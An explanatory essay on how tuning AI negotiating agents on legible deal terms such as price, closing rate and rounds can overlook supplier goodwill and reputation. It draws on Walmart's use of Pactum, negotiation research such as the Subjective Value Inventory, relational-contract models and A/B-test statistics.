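# How tuning AI negotiators on measurable deal terms can erode goodwill and reputation

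## How AI negotiators are tuned and what their scores count

An AI negotiator is a software agent, today usually a large language model with instructions, that exchanges offers with another party and can agree to a price or contract terms within limits its user has set. Large companies use these agents mostly in purchasing, to renegotiate contracts with suppliers too small to justify a human buyer's time. The companies and their software vendors improve the agents by looking at results. The first results they get are the terms of the signed contract: the price, the discount, and the number of days until payment. The contract doesn't record how the supplier felt about the talks or what it will do for the buyer next year.

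In an invented example, a manufacturer tries two AI agents to negotiate the price of a year's supply of parts. Agent A settles at $100,000. Agent B bargains harder and settles at $98,000, so B looks $2,000 better. But in one year out of five there is a shortage, and a rush delivery from a willing supplier is then worth $30,000 to the manufacturer. Suppliers that dealt with A always help, while those that dealt with B help half the time. The expected value of that help is $6,000 a year under A (a fifth of $30,000) and $3,000 under B. The $3,000 lost in help exceeds the $2,000 saved on price, so the manufacturer is $1,000 worse off with B.

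The manufacturer is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf the agent negotiates, and the supplier is the *counterpart*. Each has a *walk-away point*, the worst price it would accept. If neither has a better offer elsewhere, the manufacturer's is $110,000 and the supplier's is $90,000. The *deal surplus* is the $20,000 between them. Agent A splits it evenly, while Agent B takes $12,000 and leaves the supplier $8,000. If a rival offered the same parts at $104,000, the manufacturer's walk-away point would drop to $104,000 and the surplus to $14,000. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an *impasse*, and neither side gets any of the surplus.

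When the two sides negotiate only price, every dollar the manufacturer gains is a dollar the supplier loses. With a second issue, both can gain. Suppose paying 30 days sooner would cost the manufacturer $500 and save the supplier, which borrows at a high rate, $1,500. Trading early payment for a $1,000 price cut leaves each side $500 better off and raises the surplus to $21,000. A score that counts only price would credit the agent with the full $1,000. The agent would get the same credit if early payment cost the manufacturer $1,500, even though the manufacturer would then lose $500 on the trade.

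### Ways of tuning an agent

Tuning is any process that changes or selects an agent by its results. The most obvious form is prompt revision, in which an engineer who dislikes the results rewrites a language-model agent's written instructions (its prompt) and runs the agent again. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave their buyer agents the goal "Obtain the lowest possible price within budget". The core of that prompt adds rules on tone and on keeping the budget secret, but doesn't mention what the seller should think of the buyer afterwards. Small settings can have large effects. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, stated in the prompt how patient each side was, meaning how much a gain shrank with each further round of talks. Those settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how the two sides divided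 the surplus.

In automatic prompt search, a program rewrites the prompt. It generates many versions, often using a language model to write variations, and runs each one through simulated negotiations. It then keeps the highest-scoring versions and repeats the process from those. No one has to read the winning prompt or intend the bargaining style it produces.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can leave its instructions unchanged. The agent goes through many negotiations, and after each one a program computes a reward, such as how many dollars below $110,000 the price was. The training algorithm then makes the moves that preceded high rewards more likely. Anything missing from the reward formula affects the result only if it correlates with something in the formula. The method is older than current language models. Zhu and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning framework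 for negotiating agents that Bakker and colleagues published in 2019.

Companies can also run an A/B test with real suppliers. They randomly assign each supplier to the current version of the agent or a new one, compare the average results after some weeks, and keep the version that did better. A test that short will usually end before any shortage occurs.

Finally, a company can leave every agent as it is and just choose among models or vendors. This is tuning too, because the company chooses by results, and its choice determines the behaviour its suppliers will meet. When Liang and Xu let models bargain against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. On the $20,000 surplus of the parts contract, a 40% share means a price of $102,000 and a 70% share means $96,000. A buyer can't get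 the lower price just by picking Qwen, though, because part of the 70% comes from Qwen's weakness as a seller. Against the best models of the other two companies, the best Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it was selling.

A vendor's fees give it a reason to focus on one measure more than another. Pactum, a company in Mountain View, California, sells software that negotiates with suppliers for large buyers. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, described two fee plans Pactum offered. One charged a yearly licence of $120,000 for three years plus a quarter of the first year's gains, less the licence fee. The other charged the same licence plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. The first plan tied Pactum's variable fee to savings and the second tied it to closed deals, and under both Pactum had earned that fee by the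 end of the first year.

### The usual scores

Most of the numbers by which companies and researchers compare negotiators are versions of five scores:

- *Price against target* is the gap between the agreed price and a price the principal set beforehand.
- *Value per closed deal* is the principal's average share of the surplus, counting only negotiations that ended in agreement.
- *Value per negotiation begun* is the same total divided by all negotiations, with each impasse counted as zero.
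- *Win rate* is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Other names for it are closing rate, deal rate and agreement rate.
- *Rounds taken* is the number of exchanges before the end, which matters when delay costs money.

These scores can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose, for this comparison only, that each agent bargains with ten suppliers like the one in the example, and that B's tougher bargaining drives away two of its ten. The target price is $99,000.

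| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price against target | $1,000 above | $1,000 below | B |
| Value per closed deal | $10,000 | $12,000 | B |
| Value per negotiation begun | $10,000 | $9,600 | A |
| Win rate | 100% | 80% | A |
| Average rounds taken | 2 | 6 | A |

A company that tunes on value per closed deal will keep B, and one that tunes on value per negotiation begun will keep A. B would need to close five deals in six to match A on the second measure. Value per negotiation begun is probably the best single score of the five, because lost deals lower it. But it leaves out the rush delivery, so if B had closed all ten deals, it would have scored $2,000 higher than A on this measure too, and the manufacturer would still have been $1,000 worse off. Counting an impasse as zero also assumes that a supplier who walks out this year will be just as willing to negotiate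 next year.

### What researchers have scored

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models in a simulated supply chain. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. If they reached no agreement, both earned zero. The researchers recorded the agreement rate, the number of rounds, the share of the largest possible surplus that the two sides achieved together, how they divided that surplus, and how often an agent signed a contract that lost money for one side.

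The models reached agreement, the first of these measures, in 98.9% of negotiations, but they differed more on the others. The weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, and the strongest tier never did. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's older Gemini-2.5-Flash each realised 98.7% of the possible surplus, but Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and Gemini-2.5-Flash 2.45. Liang and Xu then accounted for delay by multiplying each side's profit by a discount factor for every round after the first. (At a factor of 0.9, a gain of $12,000 agreed in round six counts as about $7,100.) After that adjustment Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 79.3% of the surplus and Qwen3-Max kept 50.8%, the lowest of the nine models. Two models that tied on one reasonable score were therefore almost 30 points apart on another. The second ranking should not be taken as the true one, because a round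 between two programs lasts seconds and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test.

Zhu and colleagues studied consumer purchases. Nine models, most of them now well behind the frontier, took turns as buyer and seller of cars, electronics and real estate. Both sides were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets. The main scores were the discount from the retail price and the seller's total profit. The study also measured the profit rate on completed sales and the deal rate. The sellers differed much as agents A and B do in the table. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but completed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models completed many sales at low profit rates. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5, without ranking first on profit rate or deal rate.

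In these two studies, the payoffs include nothing after the contract, the parties never meet again, and no third party hears how either of them behaved. A model that bullied its way to a discount would therefore lose nothing unless the bullying caused an impasse. This design is sensible for measuring bargaining skill, but it is not universal. An MIT competition between AI negotiators also looked at counterpart satisfaction, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). But a company that used either of the two studies' rankings to choose a model would be choosing based on deal terms alone.

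### Walmart, Pactum and other users

By 2026 companies were using AI negotiators for binding contracts, with different amounts of human control. Revilla and Saenz (2025) reported in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart used AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, the shipping company, a human expert approved the final agreement, and Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used systems that could adjust terms only within set limits. Vertice (2026) launched an agent that negotiates software purchases and lets the customer choose its tone and whether to prioritize price, payment terms or contract length. The company claims average savings of 18% over more than 4,000 negotiations. Private individuals' use of AI negotiators is less developed, though Liang and Xu mention an agent that bargains for sellers on Xianyu,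 an Alibaba marketplace, and a trial in which Anthropic's employees let its Claude models trade their belongings.

Walmart's work with Pactum has the longest public record. According to Kahn's 2021 article, Pactum's staff first asked the buyer for its targets on price, delivery, payment dates and guarantees, the trade-offs it would accept, and the limits it would not cross. A chatbot then asked the supplier about its preferences and looked for the package worth the most to the buyer, while trying to leave the supplier with a satisfactory deal. Martin Rand, Pactum's co-founder, told Kahn that the system tried different tactics and got better with each negotiation, but the article does not give a measure of "better". Mary Lacity, a University of Arkansas professor who studied the software, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in 2023 (*Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals*) that it would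 not generate options beyond those the buyer had deemed acceptable, so it was not a free-running language model in this period.

Walmart began with suppliers of equipment for its own use, such as shopping carts, rather than goods for resale. Reported savings vary by source and date. In 2021 Rand claimed gains of 2.8% to 6.8% on each supplier deal for a large customer such as Walmart. In January 2023 Pactum said it had closed deals with 68% of the Walmart suppliers it approached, at an average saving of 3%. *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, an article in the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz that drew on a Bloomberg report, attributed both figures to Walmart itself. Later in 2023 Lacity and her colleague Remko van Hoek gave a higher range, 7% to 10%, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. By then Walmart had extended the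 chatbot to larger suppliers and more countries, which may explain some of the gap. Lacity and van Hoek are academics, not vendors, but they had also published an article on the project with two Walmart managers, so their figures are not fully independent.

In return, suppliers received better termination conditions, earlier payment and chances to sell more to Walmart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. Most of the small suppliers were glad to negotiate with Walmart at all, because they had previously received standard contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Compared with no negotiation, a chatbot that trades across several issues could well improve a supplier's view of the buyer.

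Pactum has since made later payment by the buyer a selling point. Its web page *Capture savings your team could never reach* says that taking ten more days to pay on $1 billion of yearly spending frees about $27 million in cash. The supplier waits ten days longer for that money, though it may get a concession elsewhere in return. Pactum claims a median gain of 30 days for its customers, but the figure covers only suppliers that agreed to longer terms. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats Pactum's statement that Walmart has used its agents to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Neither source gives the number of days for Walmart.

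Supplier opinion, the closest this record comes to a measure of goodwill, looks favourable, but the exact figures are uncertain. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* relayed Bloomberg's 2023 finding that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. Pactum now gives 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms. Lacity and van Hoek reported that 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and that 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. A company release summarised in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* has 83% finding it easy to use, so either there were two surveys or someone attached the number to the wrong question. All of these answers concern the experience of negotiating, and a supplier who likes the chatbot may still resent the terms and be slow to respond in a shortage.

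Walmart's managers see little of the talks as they happen. Darren Carithers, a vice president for its international business, told Bloomberg that the company enters its requirements and the software reports the result at the end. Pactum's customers today also get a record of every offer and counteroffer for audit, and live dashboards that show active negotiations, completed agreements, savings and supplier response rates.

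## What relationship value is and what it is worth

*Relationship value* is what a principal gains in later dealings from how the current one was conducted, plus whatever the principal values in the relationship for its own sake. It includes a supplier's willingness to put the buyer's rush order next winter ahead of another customer's, which Pactum's dashboards don't show.

### Goodwill and reputation

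*Goodwill* is a counterpart's willingness to deal again, help or forgive beyond what the contract requires. A supplier shows goodwill when it overlooks a late payment, but not when it simply delivers on the agreed date. *Reputation* is what third parties expect of the principal because of how it has treated others. If a supplier feels cheated but tells nobody, the principal can lose goodwill and keep its reputation. If the supplier complains to its trade association, the principal also loses standing with firms it has never dealt with.

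Politeness, trust and fairness can all contribute to goodwill, but each can exist without it. A chatbot can thank a supplier in every message and still push payment back by a month. A supplier can trust a harsh buyer to pay on time and still not want to do it favours. A supplier that got half of the surplus may resent how long it had to argue for it.

Negotiators can benefit from a reputation for either strictness or cooperation. *Getting to less* (Hart and Schweitzer, 2020) reviews earlier experiments, some of which linked a reputation for strictness to better terms in one-off deals. Others linked a reputation for cooperation to more opportunities to negotiate, and sometimes to better economic results. Which reputation is worth more probably depends on how much of the principal's business comes from people who can choose whether to deal with it.

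### Value that pays later and value for its own sake

A grocer who buys eggs from his neighbour might avoid pushing her for the lowest price because she could sell to someone else next spring. He might also avoid it because he doesn't want to treat a neighbour that way. Only the first reason depends on whether treating her well will earn him money later.

Relationship value is different from decency, as a final sale shows. Suppose a man who is about to emigrate sells his car to a stranger. They will never meet again, and nobody else will hear about the sale. The buyer obviously needs a car by Monday and would pay $5,000, but the man settles for $4,700. Goodwill and reputation are worth nothing to him here, so he gave up the $300 to treat her decently.

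This test can mislead, because a sale between strangers removes the relationship as well as its future. The grocer might bargain hard with a stranger and still care about his neighbour for her own sake. The better test for him is his last sale to her before she moves away, when they still have a relationship but expect no future sales.

The sale also has to be final, with nothing left to be done. George Mason University's *How Negotiators Should Decide Whether to Play Nice or Rough* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants played a boss negotiating salary with a new sales employee. For some, the boss's payoff depended on the employee's later effort, and for others it depended on luck. Only in the effort version could a damaged relationship cost the boss money. A car sold as is resembles the luck version. But if the seller has promised to fix the brakes before handing it over,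 the buyer has a reason to stay on good terms with him until then.

Evidence from the ultimatum game suggests that people give up money for reasons other than future business. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Players often sacrifice money over fairness even when they don't know who the other player is. Generous offers are weak evidence, since the proposer may only be trying to avoid rejection. Rejections of low offers are stronger evidence, because in a single anonymous round the responder loses money and gets nothing back later.

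When the principal is a company, someone has to decide whose values count. The owners of a family firm may well want to go easy on a struggling supplier. A purchasing manager who does so without their agreement is spending the owners' money on his own preference.

### Promises that no court enforces

Much of the later value of a business relationship rests on promises outside the written contract. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published a study of Wisconsin manufacturers, based on interviews with businessmen and lawyers. He found that firms often planned their contracts loosely and settled disputes without mentioning the contract or threatening to sue. They honored their commitments largely because they wanted to keep doing business with each other and cared what others in the trade thought of them.

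Economists call such arrangements *relational contracts*. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in a 2002 paper on the theory of the firm, defined them as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. Unlike a formal contract, which needs terms that a court can check, a relational contract can depend on things that only the two parties can observe, such as whether a supplier tried its best. But since no court will enforce it, each party must find it worthwhile to keep its word.

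In an invented example, a laundry washes a hotel's linen and has promised to keep a van free for it on busy weekends. Neither side wrote the promise down, because a judge would struggle to establish whether a van had been free. One weekend, another customer offers the laundry a job that needs the van and would bring in an extra $10,000. If the laundry takes the job, the hotel will find another laundry. After the normal cost of keeping the promise, the hotel's business is worth $3,000 a year more to the laundry than the next-best use of its capacity.

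Let *V* be that yearly value and *G* the one-time gain from breaking the promise. Let *δ* be what a dollar due in a year is worth today, allowing for interest and for the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason. The laundry keeps its promise if

V × δ / (1 − δ) > G

The fraction is the sum of δ, δ², δ³ and so on, one term for each future year. If δ is 0.9, the fraction is 9 and the relationship is worth $27,000, so the laundry turns down the $10,000. If δ is 0.7, the relationship is worth only $7,000 and the laundry takes the job. The two options are worth the same when δ is about 0.77. If both sides know that this is their last weekend of business, the left side is zero and the laundry has no reason except conscience to keep the van free.

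Reputation can give the laundry a reason to keep its promise even when δ is low. Suppose two other hotels, each also worth $3,000 a year to the laundry, would leave if they heard it had broken its promise. Breaking it would then cost the laundry $21,000 even at a δ of 0.7, so the laundry keeps its word.

The price of the laundry's services also affects whether it keeps its promise. If δ is again 0.9 and the hotel's negotiating agent gets the price down by $2,000 a year, the hotel is worth only $1,000 a year to the laundry, or $9,000 in total. That is less than the $10,000 the laundry can get by breaking its promise, so it has a reason to break it even if it isn't angry about the price. The hotel saves $2,000 a year, but it has made a bad deal if the promise was worth more than that to it.

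The calculation assumes that both sides agree on what the promise was, which can fail when conditions change. In one laboratory trading game, buyers and sellers knew that their situation would change but not how. Pairs who had agreed on a broad principle at the start did better after the change than those who hadn't. This finding is only a correlation, and pairs who think to agree on a principle may also be better at working together.

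### The Subjective Value Inventory

The laundry's decision needs no feelings, but people who have just negotiated usually have some, and a researcher can ask about them straight away. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose, the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI). By *subjective value* they meant the "social, perceptual, and emotional consequences of a negotiation", a definition that Elfenbein and Curhan (2012), in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, later repeated. The SVI has sixteen questions, four on each of these parts:

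- *Feelings about the instrumental outcome*: whether the negotiator is happy with the terms.
- *Feelings about the self*: whether the negotiator saved face and did the right thing.
- *Feelings about the process*: for example, whether the other side listened.
- *Feelings about the relationship*: whether there is trust, and whether the negotiation left the relationship undamaged.

The last two parts are closely related, and the researchers treated them as halves of a broader factor, *rapport*. The questionnaire can also cover an impasse, and the course handout *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (2005) instructs people who reached no agreement to answer as many questions as they can.

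To decide what to include in the questionnaire, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu first asked 103 people (43 students, 32 members of the public in Boston, and 28 union and management negotiators) to recall one business negotiation and one personal negotiation from the past year and list everything that had mattered to them. Their answers fell into 20 categories. The terms of the deal came up most often, but half of the participants didn't mention them. Those who did rated them about as important as the other things on their lists, with averages of 5.38 and 5.31 respectively on a seven-point scale for business negotiations.

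Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted examples from the 20 categories into piles, and a statistical analysis of which examples they put together produced the four parts. The researchers wrote a long list of questions, used answers from 141 business students to choose the best sixteen, and checked the four-part structure on another 272.

The last study tested whether SVI answers predicted whom people would want to work with again. At MIT, 104 master's students negotiated a fictional sale of recycling equipment with a randomly assigned partner and filled in the SVI. Students with better deals were somewhat happier with their terms, but no happier about themselves, the process or the relationship. Near the end of the course, the students rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for another exercise that would count towards their grade. Those who had reported higher subjective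 value were more eager to team up with the same person. The quality of their deal did not predict this eagerness.

The students' own feelings predicted whether they would want to work with the same person again, which is close to goodwill. A company that wants to know how much goodwill it has with a supplier would therefore need to survey the supplier, because the supplier may have felt terrible about talks that the company's own negotiator felt great about.

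### From feelings to later results

Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, measured the subjective value and the economic terms that people got from negotiating their job offers, then surveyed them a year later. People with higher subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms had no apparent effect on any of these. Since replacing staff is expensive, this suggests that an employer could lose money by pushing down a salary in an unpleasant negotiation.

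But nobody assigned people at random to a pleasant or unpleasant negotiation. An employer that negotiates considerately might also be a good place to work, in which case the negotiation would predict how people later felt about the job without causing it. Cheerful people might also rate both the negotiation and the job more highly. In the MIT exercise, subjective value had no significant correlation with personality traits, which is some evidence against that explanation. Those students had random partners and identical instructions, though, whereas job seekers choose their employers. The study of job seekers also measured the *intention* to leave, and many people who intend to leave their jobs stay.

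A survey of business students and alumni is consistent with this. According to Vanderbilt University's *Employers beware* (2008), employers' aggressive tactics affected how new employees saw the company for months and even years. One such tactic is the "exploding" offer, for example a $15,000 signing bonus that shrinks every day until the candidate accepts. Respondents were recalling how employers had recruited them, so someone who came to dislike a job may have remembered the recruitment as worse than it was.

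*The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) tested whether subjective value predicts later economic results. Participants negotiated twice. Those with higher subjective value after the first round got better economic results in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterparts, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. They also had a stronger desire to negotiate with the same person again, but better economic results were not associated with that desire.

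The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people felt good because they had won and then won again. It doesn't rule out that some pairs just got on well, and therefore enjoyed the first round and found more mutual gains in the second. To show that feelings caused the later results, an experimenter would have to change the feelings while keeping the pairs and the terms comparable. Still, the gain in joint results matters for a principal because it means that the extra money earned by people who felt good did not come entirely from their counterparts.

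### Bargaining that lowers effort afterwards

In each of their six studies, Hart and Schweitzer randomly assigned participants, who played an employee, either to bargain over their pay or to receive a fixed offer. The "employer" was an assistant following a script. Participants then did a task that earned money for the employer, working as much or as little as they liked within a time limit. Their own pay was already settled, so any effort was close to a gift.

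In the first study, the fixed offer was 250 points out of the employer's budget of 500. In the bargaining version, the employer opened at 150 and raised its offer in steps up to 250, which most participants got. The task was counting the letter "e" in strings of letters. Participants who had bargained completed an average of 24.7 strings correctly, compared with 34.2 for those who hadn't.

| Study | Participants | Work done | After bargaining | After a fixed offer | Difference | Gap in standard deviations |
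|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | Letter strings | 24.7 | 34.2 | −28% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 162 | Words in essays | 96.4 | 132.6 | −27% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 259 | Sliders placed | 37.9 | 44.0 | −14% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 190 | Letter strings | 21.5 | 26.4 | −19% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 188 | Letter strings | 23.9 | 29.6 | −19% | 0.36 |
| 6 | 232 | Items moved | 31.0 | 40.7 | −24% | 0.23 |

The effects are small to moderate but all go in the same direction. In Studies 3 and 6, the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other variables, such as the pay participants had expected.

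We can also use the first study to estimate roughly what bargaining would have been worth to a real employer. A few participants accepted less than 250 points, so bargaining reduced the average wage to about 242, a saving of 8 points. But each correct string earned the employer 5 points, and it lost about 47 points from the reduced work. Bargaining would therefore have left the employer about 39 points worse off, although someone who looked only at the agreed wage would have concluded that the employer had gained.

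These studies assigned participants at random, so they are the best evidence here that what happens in a negotiation can change the deal's value after signing. It is less certain why this happens. Participants who had bargained saw more conflict between themselves and the employer, and Hart and Schweitzer argued that this was why they worked less. But participants answered the questions about conflict after the task, so some may have worked little for other reasons and then described the employer in a way that justified it.

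Hart and Schweitzer also compared bargaining with not bargaining, whereas a company tuning an AI negotiator is usually choosing between softer and harder bargaining. In Studies 4 and 6, the employer who bargained was also rude, beginning with "let's get this over with" and could end with "250 or you get nothing", so these studies measure the effect of bargaining and rudeness together. In a supplementary study, they found that friendlier bargaining reduced the harm.

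This may be why Walmart's small suppliers could be glad to negotiate with a chatbot after years of take-it-or-leave-it contracts. They had a chance of getting something in return. Hart and Schweitzer's participants, by contrast, mostly ended up with the same wage the others got without asking, and they also learned that the employer had hoped to pay 150.

Study 5 suggests that satisfaction surveys can miss a drop in effort. Some participants negotiated a contract with three issues, which left room for mutually beneficial trades, while others had a fixed contract. Those who bargained rated the process higher afterwards (3.31 against 2.87 on a seven-point scale), and their trust in the employer wasn't significantly different, but they did 19% less work. The same could be true of the Walmart suppliers who preferred the chatbot.

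### When attention to the relationship is wasteful

Caring about the relationship can also make a deal worse for both sides. Suppose a job candidate would value working near home at $8,000 a year, and this would cost the employer $2,000. The employer would value an early start at $6,000, which would cost the candidate $1,000. If each grants the other's wish in full, the candidate gains $7,000 and the employer $4,000. But if both are anxious not to seem demanding, they might compromise halfway on each issue without ever saying how much they care about it. They would then gain only half as much, $3,500 and $2,000, though each would probably think the other had been reasonable.

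Curhan, Neale, Ross and Rosencranz-Engelmann found something like this in an experiment published in 2008. Pairs of strangers simulated an employment negotiation inside a company. Some read that the company was egalitarian and others that it was hierarchical. The pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient economic outcomes but had higher *relational capital*, meaning a better relationship afterward. Since the experimenters assigned the descriptions, the company's culture plausibly caused both effects. Whether the trade was worth it depends on what the pairs would have done with the better relationship. It might well be worth it for two people who will work together for ten years, but not for the man selling his car.

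Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008), in *Negotiators who give too much*, studied the same problem in individuals. They examined the economic costs of being so concerned about others that you neglect yourself, both when the parties are dividing a fixed sum and when they could create joint gains. A company whose human buyers negotiate like this could gain a lot from an AI agent that asks for the terms the company wants.

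A principal can sometimes build goodwill without accepting worse terms. *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reported research in which women got the same financial results as men while building better relationships with their counterparts. In the two-round study by Curhan and colleagues, good feelings were associated with higher joint gains later. I think these results together suggest that liking the other side helps people share information, while fear of offending them stops people from asking.

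The goodwill an employer pays for can also belong to its employee. A buyer who has lunch with the same sales representative every month may pay $5,000 a year too much because she enjoys the friendship, and when she changes jobs the friendship goes with her. The evidence for the SVI doesn't show how common this is. Besides rating possible teammates, the MIT students said whether they would want their counterpart as a business partner and would stay in touch. Those benefits help the student's own career, and an employer would share in them only while the student worked there. Likewise, a negotiator's relief at having saved face is part of subjective value, but is usually worth nothing to the company. An AI agent has no career or friendships of its own, so replacing the buyer with one avoids the overpayment, but the company also loses anything the supplier would do for her and not for a company.

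### When the counterpart is software

The definition of goodwill also applies when a supplier uses an AI negotiator, because it concerns what the counterpart is ready to do, not what it feels. If the supplier's system fills rush orders first for customers that accepted reasonable terms last year, those customers have the supplier's goodwill in every sense that affects their business.

However, that readiness requires a record of past dealings that affects later decisions, kept by either the software or the people behind it. A language model that starts each negotiation without a record of the last one can't reward or punish a buyer for it. The laundry kept its promise only because the hotel would have noticed a breach, remembered it and left. If the hotel's agent has no memory and no person at the hotel checks, the laundry can break the promise without losing the hotel's business.

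Where people do, their goodwill depends on what reaches them. A sales manager who never reads the transcript won't know whether the buyer's agent was courteous, but she will see the price and the payment date. Courtesy would therefore earn the buyer less goodwill than in a negotiation between two people, while hard terms would reduce goodwill about as much. If she reads a summary, its wording could matter more than anything the agents wrote to each other. A model can also fill in the SVI, but its ratings don't measure the supplier's goodwill unless someone connects them to the supplier's later decisions.

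Someone who values fair treatment for its own sake has to consider the person an AI agent represents, even if the agent has no interests of its own. An egg farmer who sends an agent to negotiate for her has to live on the price it agrees to, so pressing the agent hard can wrong her.

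## Why goodwill and reputation escape measurement

The manufacturer in the parts example would have kept Agent A if the agents' scores had included the help the company could expect in a shortage. To include that help, the company would have had to record it and connect it to the agent that earned it before choosing between the two. Companies can easily do this with prices, but it is hard to do with goodwill and reputation.

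### Legible and illegible value

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments learned to keep track of the people they ruled. Premodern officials knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land or even identities. To tax and conscript people more easily, states fitted local customs for naming people and holding land into a standard grid that central officials could record and monitor. Permanent surnames, uniform weights and land surveys all served this aim, which Scott called *legibility*. He compared it to beekeeping. Taking honey from an old straw hive usually meant driving off the bees, and often destroyed the colony. A modern hive keeps the honey apart from the brood in vertical frames, so the keeper can remove and weigh the honey and check on the colony.

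For an AI negotiator, a narrower sense of "legible" is enough. Value is *legible* if the tuning process records it and can attribute it to the agent's conduct, and *illegible* otherwise.

Goodwill and reputation may be measurable even when they are missing from an agent's score. The plant manager may know exactly which suppliers helped last winter, but the engineers tuning the agent can't use that knowledge if she never writes it down. If the warehouse logs every rush delivery, someone still has to connect the log to the software that scores the agents. And if a supplier dealt with Agent A in spring and Agent B in autumn, even a complete log won't show which agent earned the supplier's help in January. Hart and Schweitzer could measure how bargaining affected later effort because they had set out to record it.

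Goodwill and reputation tend to be hard to measure for four reasons: their benefits come late, they come rarely, some of the effect reaches firms outside the deal, and companies seldom have a record of what would have happened with a different agent. An A/B test on the parts contract can illustrate all four. The manufacturer takes 200 similar suppliers and randomly assigns 100 to agent A and 100 to agent B. As before, B gets a price $2,000 lower, but its suppliers help in only half of all shortages, while A's always help. Each supplier makes a different part, and each part runs short in one year out of five.

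### Delay

The manufacturer knows every price on the day of signing, but it may wait years for a particular supplier's first shortage. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2019 discussion of the main challenges in experiments at technology companies, where the top concern was how to learn about long-term effects when most experiments run for two weeks or less. If B saved $2,000 per supplier each year and did no harm to goodwill, every extra year of testing would cost the manufacturer $200,000 on the 100 suppliers it left with A.

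Some late effects are common, and a patient company could detect them easily. If every supplier that had negotiated with B added $1,000 to its quote the following year, the manufacturer would see 100 increases at the first renewal. But by then its engineers might have rewritten B's prompt five times and moved B to a newer model. They would have to work out which version had annoyed the suppliers, and whether the current one still did.

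### Rarity

Help in a shortage is rare as well as late. Over a full year, the manufacturer should record help from about 20% of A's suppliers and 10% of B's. To judge whether a gap of 10 percentage points could be luck, a statistician compares it with its *standard error*, the typical amount by which chance shifts such a gap up or down. With 100 suppliers in each group, the standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.05

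or 5 points, so the gap is two standard errors wide. That is roughly the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant. But chance also affects the gap that the manufacturer actually observes, and when the true gap sits right at the threshold, a test reaches it only about half the time. After one quarter, the expected figures are 5% and 2.5%. That gap is less than one standard error wide, and the test would find a significant loss of help only about 15% of the time.

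Prices are much easier to compare. If they have a standard deviation of $3,000 across suppliers, B's $2,000 advantage is nearly five standard errors as soon as the contracts are signed.

| What the manufacturer records | Agent A | Agent B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price at signing | $100,000 | $98,000 | 4.7 |
| Suppliers that helped, one quarter | 5% | 2.5% | 0.9 |
| Suppliers that helped, one year | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
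| Shortages in which the supplier helped, one year | 100% | 50% | 4.5 |

The last row uses the same events as the row above it, but assumes the manufacturer also records refusals. Each group should have about 20 shortages in a year. A's suppliers help in all 20, while B's help in 10 and refuse in the other 10. If the two agents affected goodwill equally, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests. A log of only rush deliveries lacks most of this evidence because it can't distinguish a supplier that refused from one that nobody asked.

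Detecting the loss of help is also easier than deciding which agent is better overall. The net loss from using B is only $1,000 per supplier, and a single rescue is worth $30,000, so a few more or fewer rescues by chance can change the total substantially. After a year, the standard error of the net figure is about $1,560 (if price and help vary independently), so B has roughly a one-in-four chance of looking better even with the value of help included. The manufacturer would need almost 1,000 suppliers in each group for the net loss to reach two standard errors.

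Consumer platforms can detect much smaller effects because they have so many users. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) randomly assigned more than five million users of an Android app store to see between one and six sponsored results. Extra slots raised revenue by up to 43%, but reduced the number of searches that led to the desired action by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. The manufacturer would need about 66,000 suppliers in each group to detect a 2.2% fall in how often suppliers help, from 20% a year to 19.56%.

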